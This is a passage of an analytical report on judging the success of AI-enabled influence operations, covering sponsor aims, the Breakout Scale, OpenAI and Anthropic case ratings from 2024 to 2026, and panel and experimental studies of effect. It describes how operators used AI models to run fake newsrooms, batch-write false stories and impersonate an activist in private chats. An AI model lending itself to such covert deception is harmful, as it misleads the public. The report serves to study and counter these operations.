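# What counts as success for an AI-enabled influence operation

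## What is an influence operation, and what can its sponsor be trying to achieve?

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to shape what a target audience thinks, attends to or does. Governments, political parties, opposition movements and private firms with paying clients all run them. The practice is older than the internet. In the Second World War, the Allies used false information to keep German forces at Calais before the Normandy landings (Jasper, Puttonen and colleagues, *Start with the End*, 2023). *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Soviet Union spread the claim in the 1980s that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory. It also counts well over a hundred operations that Meta and Twitter removed after 2016.

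Many operations now use artificial intelligence (AI), which lets a small team publish far more than it could before. Whether the extra material achieves anything depends on what the sponsor wanted from it.

### Drawing the boundary

Goldstein and colleagues at OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory define an influence operation as any attempt to sway the opinions of a target audience by covert or deceptive means. The message does not have to be false, so a true story counts if fake accounts spread it. The sponsor does not have to be foreign either. In 2020, for example, Facebook suspended fake personas that targeted a Brazilian audience and that it linked to Brazilian lawmakers and to President Jair Bolsonaro.

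The word "opinions" is a little narrow, because the same researchers include operations that only distract people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a wider definition that covers perceptions, beliefs and behaviour. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) focuses on concealment, defining an operation as covert when its operators hide their true identity or intentions.

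Concealment distinguishes an influence operation from similar activities. A state broadcaster that argues its government's case under its own name is producing open propaganda. Advertisers also want to change behaviour, but viewers can normally see who is selling. A person who shares a false story in good faith has made an honest mistake, even if an operation planted the story. This last case matters for measurement because the person belongs to the authentic audience, meaning real people outside the operation. Their share is a sign that the story has spread, while a share from one of the operation's own accounts is just more output.

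In practice, these categories overlap. Anthropic found staff of Russian state media, an open propaganda system, using Claude to pass claims through chains of outlets until the claims looked independently confirmed. In another of Anthropic's cases, a French advertising agency ran fake newsrooms.

### What AI does in an operation

In the nine influence operations that Anthropic's report covers, AI did much more than write posts. The French agency used Claude to write and rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fabricated news sites, under the names of invented journalists. A Turkish company built a platform to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and to run about a thousand fake accounts. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to draft employment contracts and score staff on their articles. The accounts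 in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

Some operators have handed nearly the whole process to AI. In the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had opened fake accounts and filled them with political posts, all with very little human involvement. The reporters described the campaigns as crude.

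All of this is output, meaning what the operation itself produces. Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement, but it had shut down several operations before they could build an audience, so its cases are not a fair sample of what finished campaigns achieve. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) makes a similar distinction: generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of a campaign's output, but its influence on public opinion remains in question.

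### What the sponsor may want

Goldstein and colleagues name three purposes: to activate people who already hold a belief, to persuade, and to distract. Judging from other operations, there are at least four more.

- Persuade people of something new. The Soviet Union wanted audiences to believe that the United States had made HIV.
- Mobilise people who already agree. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, brought protesters and counter-protesters to an Islamic centre in Houston.
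- Distract. When an awkward story about a government takes hold, its operators post rival theories and unrelated scandals.
- Use up an opponent's resources. An operator might forge a stream of letters from an election office, so that its staff spend polling week issuing denials.
- Silence critics. Chinese operators used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026).
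- Weaken trust. An operator spreads so many fakes that people begin to doubt genuine footage as well.
- Satisfy a paymaster. A contractor supplies a million artificial views because views are what the client can see.

The last aim sounds like a joke, but it explains a lot of behaviour. The operator of the Malaysian platform had dashboards that counted the likes and views its fake accounts produced, and Anthropic saw a request for exactly one million artificial views on one politician's account. Goldstein and colleagues note that intelligence agencies have inflated the impact of their own operations for bureaucratic gain. People in the same operation can want different things, too. The client may want to win an election and the contractor to renew the contract, while the employee at the keyboard wants a good monthly report. (The accounts that OpenAI described in June 2026 also used ChatGPT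 to polish their work reports.)

Goldstein and colleagues also distinguish two ways an operation can have an impact. The first is through the content of its messages, which can persuade people, reinforce their views, or distract them from other things. The quality of the messages matters if the aim is persuasion, but much less if the aim is distraction. The second is through its effect on trust, because people who suspect that any message might be fake may stop believing credible sources, whatever the fakes were about.

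Exposure by a platform usually weakens a persuasion campaign, because the accounts disappear and readers learn who was behind them. But damage to trust can continue after exposure, and the news that fake accounts were widespread may add to the damage.

### From output to political result

An operation meant to change politics by changing minds succeeds only if a chain of events occurs. The operator produces output, real people see it, some of them change a belief, some of those people act differently, and enough of them do so to alter a political result.

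In an invented example, an operator wants the voters of a coastal region to reject a new port in a referendum. Its fake accounts show posts to 50,000 of them, and 2%, or 1,000 people, switch from supporting the port to opposing it. Half of those people vote, so the operation moves 500 votes from one side to the other. If the port still wins by 3,000 votes, the operation has not changed the outcome.

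Each link in the chain can fail. Output may never reach anyone, because the platform removes the accounts or because their only followers are other fakes. Goldstein and colleagues point out that people who do see a message tend to resist it if it contradicts a settled attitude or is poorly argued, and some readers already agreed with it. A changed belief may not lead to any action. Jasper and colleagues, writing for the Dutch army, say that a change in beliefs or emotions has little impact unless favourable behaviour follows. That rule makes sense for an army that wants enemy soldiers to surrender, but it is too strict for a sponsor whose aim is general distrust, which can do harm without any single act that an observer could count. Even when behaviour does change, the change may be too rare to matter, or officials may ignore it.

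*Assessing and Evaluating Department of Defense Efforts to Inform, Influence, and Persuade* (Paul, Yeats and colleagues, 2015), a RAND reference book, distinguishes two ways an operation can fail. In program failure, the planned output is never produced, so the idea behind it goes untested. In theory failure, the output is produced as planned but the expected change does not follow. If the port operator lost its accounts before posting anything, that was program failure. If 50,000 people read the posts and none of them changed as expected, that was theory failure. AI writing can fix a program failure caused by a shortage of writers, but it will fix a theory failure only if readers did not respond because the writing was bad.

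Several aims need only part of this chain, or none of it. Distracting people does not require changing their beliefs. False reports against a dissident's account are aimed only at the moderators or software that decide whether to suspend it. A contractor who wants only to satisfy a client may be finished once the output exists.

### Doing the task and changing something

Military planners measure whether a force did its task separately from whether anything changed. *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual that the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA) writes for the US armed services, defines a measure of performance as an indicator of how well a force executes an action. A measure of effectiveness tracks change in the state of a system by comparing observations over time. ALSSA gives three reasons why a completed task may leave the situation as it was: it was the wrong task, the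 force did it badly, or the adversary countered it.

The manual lists messages delivered to a target audience as a measure of performance. *Notes from Joint Publication 3-13 Information Operations* (2021) describes older US doctrine, which states more bluntly that the measure of performance for any single action should be whether the target audience was exposed to it. On that view, reach, the number of accounts or people who were shown the content, measures whether a task was completed, because it shows that the message arrived. The same applies to the claims of Andrés Sepúlveda, an imprisoned Colombian operative who worked on elections across Latin America and judged success partly by how fast other people picked up planted rumours. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, argues that "Evidence of activity is not the same as proof of effect" and objects that the speed at which rumours were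 picked up is little evidence of how anyone voted.

To measure effectiveness, an analyst needs a baseline, a record of how things stood before the operation began. ALSSA wants staff to establish one before execution. But a baseline only shows that something changed. Other causes may have been at work over the same weeks, so ALSSA tells analysts to test several explanations for a change.

### The counterfactual

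An outcome, in the strict sense, is a change that the operation caused. To identify one, an analyst needs to compare what happened with what would have happened without the operation (the counterfactual).

Suppose that opposition to the port rose from 40% of voters before the posts began to 46% afterwards. The operator will claim six percentage points in its report to the client. In a similar region along the coast, where nobody saw the posts, opposition rose from 40% to 44% over the same period, perhaps because the cost estimate for the port had gone up. If the two regions would otherwise have moved together, the operation added only two points, and the operator has claimed three times the actual effect by leaving out the comparison. A before-and-after comparison can also understate the effect. If opposition had stayed at 40% where the posts ran and fallen from 40% to 38% elsewhere, the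 operation would again have made a two-point difference, but the before-and-after comparison would have shown no effect.

It is sometimes easy to tell what would have happened without an influence operation. As Goldstein and colleagues say, the Houston protests would not have taken place without the Internet Research Agency, so the protests themselves count as an effect. Their other example, a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans believed that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory, is weaker evidence of an effect. Some of those people might have come to suspect the government without any Soviet help, and the percentage doesn't show how many.

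### Success depends on the aim

Even a proven effect may not be a success. In *Measuring Effects and Success in Influence Operations*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, Carrier-Sabourin (2011) uses "success" only for effects that match the commander's objectives. An effect can work against those objectives or be too small to achieve them, as in the port referendum, where the two-point effect was real but the operator still lost.

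The same campaign can therefore fail by one standard and succeed by another. In an interview in Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Darren Linvill of Clemson University argues that the Russian campaign Storm-1516 is trying to change what people talk about, and not necessarily what they think. Linvill and colleagues followed 11 of its invented stories about President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's luxury purchases and found that, on average, a story accounted for about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared. That figure doesn't show whether anyone came to think worse of Zelenskyy, so the campaign may have succeeded at redirecting attention even if it persuaded nobody.

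An analyst who looks at the results first can nearly always find one of the seven possible aims that the campaign met, so almost no operation would count as a failure. Wanless asks analysts to establish who is behind a campaign, and what they wanted, before looking for effects. That information is often missing, but AI developers sometimes have part of it because operators use their models to plan. Anthropic, for example, found doctrine manuals and target databases among the material that operators had produced with Claude. Anthropic loses sight of an operation once the content is published, which is roughly when a social media platform can start to observe it.

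## How do investigators rate operations today?

Investigators who uncover an influence operation can usually see where its posts went and who repeated them. They seldom learn what readers came to believe, and they may not know what the sponsor wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore rate operations with the Breakout Scale. It has six categories, and a higher one means the content spread further beyond the community or platform where the operators planted it. The scale doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

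Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the network-analysis company Graphika, introduced the scale in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020). He gave more detailed rules in an essay for a collection by Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022), *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators*, and later joined OpenAI.

### The six categories

A rater asks how many communities saw the content and how many platforms it was on. Nimmo defines a community as like-minded people who get news or other content from the same source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. He also counts newspapers, broadcasters and the public statements of celebrities as platforms.

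- Category 1: the content stays in one community on one platform. A partisan Facebook page belongs here if its posts never leave its own following, even when that following runs to thousands.
- Category 2: the content appears on several platforms but stays in the community where the operators posted it, or it reaches several communities on a single platform. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, where real users mostly ignored them. In October 2019 the Internet Research Agency reached Black Lives Matter supporters, gun-rights supporters and conservatives, but only on Instagram.
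- Category 3: several communities share the content on each of several platforms. The pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage managed this in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela began to pick up its material.
- Category 4: the content leaves social media and the mainstream media report it uncritically. In 2017 the Los Angeles Times ran an article about Starbucks that included two tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts.
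- Category 5: a celebrity or politician amplifies the content. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, did so before the 2019 election by presenting leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online.
- Category 6: the operation has a direct effect on policy, diplomacy or events, or poses a credible risk of one. Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event run by an operation known as Indian Chronicles.

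Nimmo changed two of the rules between 2020 and 2022. Category 4 originally required only that mainstream media amplify the content. The later version requires them to report it uncritically, though they need not endorse the claims. Category 6 originally included any operation that called for violence. Under the later version, the operators must show intent and apparent ability in specific detail, so a vague threat no longer qualifies.

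Nimmo ordered the categories by how much exposure he judged each would bring. Celebrities rank above newspapers because a candidate's statement tends to bring coverage from many outlets at once, and a pop star can reach people who never follow the news. Nobody has measured the distance between categories, so a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2, and averaging ratings would mean little.

A long campaign can also earn different ratings at different times, so a single rating can't describe all of it. Nimmo gave one Spamouflage video about the American epidemic a 2 because it circulated only among the operation's own accounts. Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted another video to 1.7 million followers, which made that moment a 5. Nimmo describes Spamouflage overall as a steady 2 with occasional jumps to 5.

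### The case for ranking spread

Nimmo designed the scale for people who have to classify an operation while it is still running. They need evidence that they can collect as soon as a post goes up and that colleagues can check, so the scale relies on posts, news articles and public statements rather than on people's beliefs. According to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, the scale's main attraction is that analysts can measure impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted.

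In the essay in Smith and colleagues, Nimmo claims only that the scale assesses "potential impact", and says that finding the actual impact would take later analysis of much larger data sets. He reasons that an operation can affect an audience only if they see its content, so a lack of viewers is a sign of failure, although reaching an audience is not enough for success.

A low rating is therefore usually more informative than a high one. If a campaign aimed to persuade the general public and nobody outside its own accounts repeated its posts, it probably failed. But that inference depends on the aim, because a partisan page in Category 1 may be very good at mobilising the thousands of people who already follow it.

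The scale also helps investigators decide what to do next. Nimmo suggests that they keep watching an operation in Category 1 or 2 until they can say with confidence who runs it. They might report a Category 3 operation to the platforms but not yet to the public, because publicity could move it into Category 4. An operation in Category 5 or 6 is more likely to need immediate exposure. Publishing a rating with the findings also makes journalists less likely to exaggerate a minor campaign and spread it further.

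Nimmo thinks investigators should not ignore operations with low ratings. Analysts could recognise Secondary Infektion's work in the British trade leak because they had already recorded its distinctive habits while it was failing to attract attention.

### Ratings from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, OpenAI announced five cases from China, Iran, Israel and Russia in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*. None rated above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Nimmo told reporters that AI helped operators with volume and translation but did not solve their main problem, distribution. He thought they would struggle unless they could put the content in front of people in a way that seemed credible (Michigan Public, 2024).

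The next Iranian cases fitted that description. In *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation*, OpenAI gave a low 2 to an operation whose posts mostly drew few or no likes, shares or comments. In early 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* gave another low 2 to an operation whose X account followed 895 others and had 157 followers. A later instalment gave a 1 to STORM-2035, whose accounts posed as Latinos and praised Iran's military power.

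Graphika reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of operations. Its November 2025 report, *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), reviewed documented campaigns that used AI, including Spamouflage and several Russian operations. AI had helped operators produce more content faster, but the content was still low quality, and engagement figures suggested that few real people saw it. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged that earlier predictions of more sophisticated and convincing operations had been largely overstated. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and its operators sometimes left their AI prompts in the articles by mistake.

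Investigators have judged CopyCop by its visibility as well as its engagement. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy note that its posts received minimal engagement, but that VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, had found that the operation achieved very high visibility. Both findings can be true, because a story can spread widely even if nobody likes the post that launched it.

Higher ratings appeared in 2026. In June, OpenAI's threat report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) still gave a Chinese campaign a 1. In October, its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* gave a 4 to an Iranian operation it called Bogus Bylines and a 5 to a Russian one, Dark Clark. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), these were the first campaigns OpenAI had reported as high-impact. Anthropic's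 September ratings ranged from 2 to 4.

The table gives the main ratings. It leaves out some cases, including four covert operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), and it can only cover operations that somebody caught.

| Published | Operation | Rater | Category | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from China, Iran, Israel and Russia | OpenAI | 2 at most | Little sign of effect |
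| Aug 2024 | Iranian posts on the US election | OpenAI | Low 2 | Several platforms, few reactions |
| Oct 2024 | Stop News (Russia) | OpenAI | 3, later 2 | Apparent partnerships with British websites |
| Early 2025 | Iranian accounts and web articles | OpenAI | Low 2 | Single-digit engagement on typical posts |
| 2025 | STORM-2035 (Iran) | OpenAI | 1 | 150 to 350 views a post, no likes or shares |
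| June 2026 | Chinese posts on US technology policy and tariffs | OpenAI | 1 | One platform, no breakout |
| Aug 2026 | International Burke Institute (Russia) | OpenAI | Low 3 | Several platforms, some authentic audience |
| Sept 2026 | French agency's fake newsrooms | Anthropic | 2 | Own sites and accounts only |
| Sept 2026 | Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | 2 | No breakout to authentic communities |
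| Sept 2026 | Iranian opposition in exile | Anthropic | 2 | Own media and amplifier accounts |
| Sept 2026 | Three Iranian state-aligned bodies | Anthropic | 3 | Sympathetic channels passed content on |
| Sept 2026 | Bangladeshi fake news | Anthropic | 3 | Matching videos on several platforms |
| Sept 2026 | Radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | 4 | Daily FM broadcasts, local news pickup |
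| Oct 2026 | Bogus Bylines (Iran) | OpenAI | 4 | Articles in real outlets |
| Oct 2026 | Dark Clark (Russia) | OpenAI | 5 | Planted stories, official denials |

The higher ratings are few, and some depend on how the raters interpreted Nimmo's categories, so they do not prove that AI has made operations more effective.

### Almost 100 articles and few reactions

The operators of Bogus Bylines invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, and publication sped up after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States in 2026. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators asked ChatGPT to assess a draft against an outlet's submission guidelines. They approved the changes and then asked for a covering email to the editor.

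OpenAI rated the operation a 4 because it placed articles in mainstream media, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes*. The articles meet Nimmo's requirement of uncritical coverage, since editors published them as genuine commentary. It is less clear that the outlets were mainstream. OpenAI described them as small to medium, focused generally on international affairs and the Middle East. Some articles appeared on the community pages of Daily Kos, where users can publish without the advance scrutiny that staff writers get, which makes those pages more like social media than a newspaper.

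The Port St. Joe Star, a Florida weekly, is a stronger example. It ran a column by the invented writer Ervin B. Hoskins, which its publisher thought suitable for local readers. The publisher did not check who Hoskins was because the column came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper for years. Nimmo counts a local newspaper's readers as a community, and these readers had no previous connection to the operation. A strict rater could exclude the Daily Kos pages and still count this as a breakout, though perhaps not one into the mainstream.

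The rating of 4 is defensible as a record that the operators got past editors, but it doesn't show how many people read the articles or whether the articles influenced them. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, though most followers will not read any given article. Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

The case also qualifies Nimmo's 2024 remark about distribution, because the operators used AI to help with distribution. But the column got into print through PeaceVoice's long relationship with the Florida paper, which ChatGPT did not create.

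### A station of its own

The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic also used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the capital, Bangui. Anthropic rated the operation 4 because the station broadcast the content daily, Telegram channels amplified it and local news outlets carried it. The operators also got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists.

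According to research that Anthropic cites, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, created and funded the station in 2017. That makes the rating harder to reconcile with Nimmo's wording. Breakout means that content leaves the place where the operators planted it, and a station founded by the sponsor's side is such a place. So on a strict reading, the daily broadcasts were distribution, and only pickup by other outlets could justify a 4.

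Anthropic seems to have used the strict reading elsewhere in the same report. It linked another operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group whose political front runs television, satellite and shortwave radio. It rated that operation a 2 because the network distributed its content through its own media and amplifier accounts. The two ratings are consistent only if the local outlets in the Central African Republic explain the difference between them.

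But a strict reading of Nimmo's categories would miss that Radio Lengo Songo had listeners. The categories describe content that starts on social media and spreads from there. An operation with its own broadcaster can have a large authentic audience from the start without ever breaking out. Anthropic found that the widest authentic reach in its nine cases came where state media distributed the content.

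### Several platforms, but how many communities?

The Bangladeshi network received a higher rating than Nimmo's rules seem to allow. One person in Gaibandha district ran it through 29 Claude accounts, using a program that wrote fake news in batches. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The operator intended this material for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy.

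Anthropic rated the network Category 3 because it saw matching videos on several channels across the three platforms. But it found no evidence that the content had reached a wider audience outside those accounts. Nimmo's Category 3 requires several communities on each platform to share the content. Without that, an operation belongs in Category 2, however many platforms its operators use. Category 3 would fit if independent people ran the channels and each channel had its own following. Anthropic could not identify the channels that published the whole output, so the evidence doesn't show whether this was the case.

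The rating of 3 for the Iranian state-aligned bodies is similarly doubtful. Channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards passed on their content on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging platform, and elsewhere. The network also paid for campaigns on more than 100 Iranian channels. If the followers of these channels are like-minded people who rely on the same sources, Nimmo would count them as one community, and the rating should again be 2.

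The International Burke Institute is harder to rate. This supposed think tank claimed an address in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia, while operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting it. Typical posts got few views, but the associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category 3, citing some signs of breakout to authentic audiences. The follower counts suggest an audience but don't show that several communities were sharing the content.

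OpenAI thought the institute mattered more for what its operators had built than for its audience. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled were copied from elsewhere. Brandt, at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made the same judgement in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. At least three of the council's current and former experts appeared on the institute's list, and none of them had heard of it. The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings. A convincing false institution could be useful to its operators for years, but the Breakout Scale does not count possible future spread.

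### A partnership that wasn't

OpenAI's rating of Stop News is an example of the scale working as Nimmo intended. The Russian operation was consistent with the work of a marketing company and ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. In October 2024 OpenAI rated it 3, largely because several British websites appeared to have "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM and independent researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fake. The operators had apparently exploited technical flaws to add their content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge.

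A year later, in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI lowered the rating to 2. Nimmo expects raters to work from incomplete data and recalculate when more arrives, so the correction is to OpenAI's credit. The case also shows that operators can fake the signs of breakout that investigators look for. A logo or an article on someone else's website is evidence of spread only if the site's owner chose to put it there.

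The lower rating stood despite some sizeable view counts. One YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, and a TikTok video reached 63,300, while the main X account had 172 followers. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the YouTube videos or that the media had cited them. In a more extreme case, the YouTube channels of the Chinese-linked network Shadow Play collected 120 million views without gaining organic engagement, according to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy. Nimmo's categories have no threshold for views, so even that total would not raise an operation's rating by itself.

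### Where the scale gives odd results

OpenAI's "low 2" and "low 3" are its own additions, since Nimmo's categories have no upper and lower ends. Both companies also describe the scale as a measure of "impact", leaving out the word "potential", which Nimmo chose deliberately. A reader who sees "impact: 4 out of 6" could easily mistake it for a finding about public opinion.

Others are part of the design. When an operation has no authentic audience, the difference between a 1 and a 2 is whether the operators posted on one platform or several. This measures output, and AI tools that manage accounts across platforms make it easy to change. So Secondary Infektion, which posted on 300 sites but got little attention, ranks above a partisan page that thousands of real people read on one site.

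*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also argues that the scale suits operations that depend on going viral and has limits with others. One part of the Iranian exile operation did not depend on going viral. Anthropic found that the operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style and hold political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people at once. Such messages could deceive everyone who received them without ever leaving a private chat.

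## How can anyone tell whether an operation changed anything?

The Breakout Scale measures how far content travelled. To test whether the content had any effect, researchers commonly use one of four methods: they measure opinion before and after, randomly assign who sees the content, follow a panel of people whose exposure is recorded, or find a case where chance exposed some people but not others.

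### Before and after

In November 2024 Calin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with almost 23% of the vote. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) reports that engagement with his campaign jumped on both platforms before the vote, and describes how a network of Telegram channels helped him reach 1.4 billion views on TikTok. Romania's Constitutional Court then annulled the result.

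The engagement came before the votes, which is consistent with the online campaign having won them, but voters may have warmed to Georgescu for other reasons and then looked up his videos. The investigative outlet VSquare points out that neither the court's decision nor the secret service's report dealt with how the operation affected the voting. The court annulled the round because the competition had been unequal and irregular, which it could decide without knowing how many votes the operation had changed.

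A before-and-after comparison needs only two measurements, but during an election campaign something else nearly always changes between them. The port referendum had an untargeted region for comparison, but Romania had no obvious equivalent because TikTok was available across the whole country.

### Deciding at random who sees what

If a researcher randomly chooses who sees the content, the groups otherwise differ only by chance, so the content probably caused any large difference afterwards. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a working copy of the TikTok app and had about 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some saw only videos unrelated to China or politics, while others saw real videos from Chinese state media or from influencers who present China favourably.

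A fifth of the participants had to watch whatever came up, and the rest could skip videos, as they would on TikTok. People who choose to keep watching a video about China probably differ from people who skip it, so the researchers compared participants by the feed they had been given, regardless of how much of it they watched.

The influencers' videos made people more favourable to China, by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale for each extra minute of video. State media made them less favourable, by about 0.05 points a minute, although the team had predicted the opposite. Participants who could skip watched both kinds for about the same length of time, so nobody could have told from viewing time that the effects ran in opposite directions. Neither kind changed how many people clicked to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen.

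This is good evidence of a short-term change in attitude, but not of a lasting one, because participants took the survey straight after watching the videos. They had also been warned that they might see Chinese government content, which doesn't happen in a covert operation. The influencers differed from state media both in what they said and in who they were, so the experiment doesn't establish which difference mattered.

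Experiments can also exaggerate effects, because they show content to people who would never have seen it otherwise. Incerti and colleagues cite earlier research that found the people most persuaded by CGTN, China's international broadcaster, are the least likely to choose to watch it.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an attempt to estimate how much of an experimental effect would survive in a real campaign. The researchers told 12 academics and campaign practitioners about a video that had moved opinion on an immigration proposal by 16 percentage points immediately after viewing. They asked what share of that effect would remain a day after people saw the video as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The real effect would be 8 points if half remained and 1.6 points if a tenth remained. Effects measured in experiments on AI-written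 messages need to be discounted in a similar way.

Random assignment is possible in a real campaign if the content is open. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 US elections. The obvious way to test a covert operation would be to send messages from fake accounts to randomly chosen users, which Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) call "highly unethical" in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*. Armed forces could in principle randomise their own campaigns. Bryant urges national security staff to use experimental methods in *Illustrative Examples of How to Measure Influence Operations*, but illustrates the advice with three fictional cases.

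### Following people whose exposure is on record

Researchers who can't choose who is exposed to an operation can ask the same people the same questions at different times and check what content from the operation reached them in between. Two teams did this for the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts, and neither found an effect.

Bail and colleagues used a survey of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. The polling company YouGov interviewed them in October 2017 and again in November. Twitter gave the researchers identifiers for 4,256 of the Agency's accounts, so they could see who had followed one of the accounts, liked or retweeted its posts, or followed someone who mentioned it.

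About 19% of the respondents had some contact of this kind. To measure a change, though, the researchers needed people whose first contact fell between the two interviews. That left 44 people, whom they compared with 1,106 others. There were six outcomes:

- how warmly respondents felt towards the other party
- how they would feel about having its supporters as relatives or colleagues
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
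- their answers to ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- how one-sided those accounts were

Contact made no detectable difference to any of them. The team also looked at a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, for which they had only the question about liberal or conservative identity. This raised the number of people with contact to 213, but the team still found no effect.

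The people most likely to have had contact with the accounts followed mainly politicians and opinion leaders from their own side. Bail and colleagues suggest that the accounts failed to polarise people because they mostly reached people who were already polarised. Contact with the accounts also made up, on average, only 0.1% of these users' likes, mentions and retweets.

The researchers acknowledge that their study can't show what happened in the 2016 election. By late 2017, Twitter had suspended many of the Agency's accounts, and the number active on a typical day had fallen from about 300 to about 100. The sample left out independents, who may be easier to sway, and the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had read the posts.

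Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the 2016 election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. YouGov interviewed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the vote, and asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the previous eight months by the accounts these people followed, and searched them for content from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign governments.

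Exposure was extremely uneven. One per cent of respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposures to the Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median for Russian posts was zero, so the average depends on a few heavy recipients.

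Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in respondents' ideology, their positions on eight issues, or how far apart they thought the candidates were. They estimated that exposure had moved the votes of 0.18% of respondents away from Donald Trump. The 90% interval ran from 1.15 points away from Trump to 0.78 points towards him, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a small effect in either direction.

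### What the Twitter results rule out

The Eady result makes a large direct effect on voting unlikely. If the true effect was at the top of the interval, and 0.78% of Twitter users switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, the margin among Twitter users would have moved by about 1.6 points, because each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other. About 21% of American adults used Twitter in 2016. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the overall margin would have moved by about a third of a point. That is less than the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin, and Clinton would have needed other states as well.

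That rough calculation depends on the estimate being unbiased. Exposure wasn't random, because people chose whom to follow. Interviewing the same people repeatedly removes the influence of fixed traits, such as upbringing, but not of anything that was changing during the campaign. For example, if the heavily exposed Republicans would otherwise have become less favorable to Trump, the posts could have prevented that without producing any visible change. The data also cover posts that appeared in people's feeds, whether or not anyone looked at them.

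A bigger gap is that the study provides little evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters, whom the operation hardly reached. Most exposures went to committed Republicans, who were going to vote for Trump anyway. An operation with better targeting could have a different result.

Eady and colleagues limit their conclusion to Twitter posts. Facebook estimated that 126 million users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content on its platform over two years, but neither study measured the effect of that content. The results also do not cover the release of hacked material, the protests that the Agency organised in Houston, or the possibility that news of the interference damaged trust in elections.

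### How many people it takes to detect half a point

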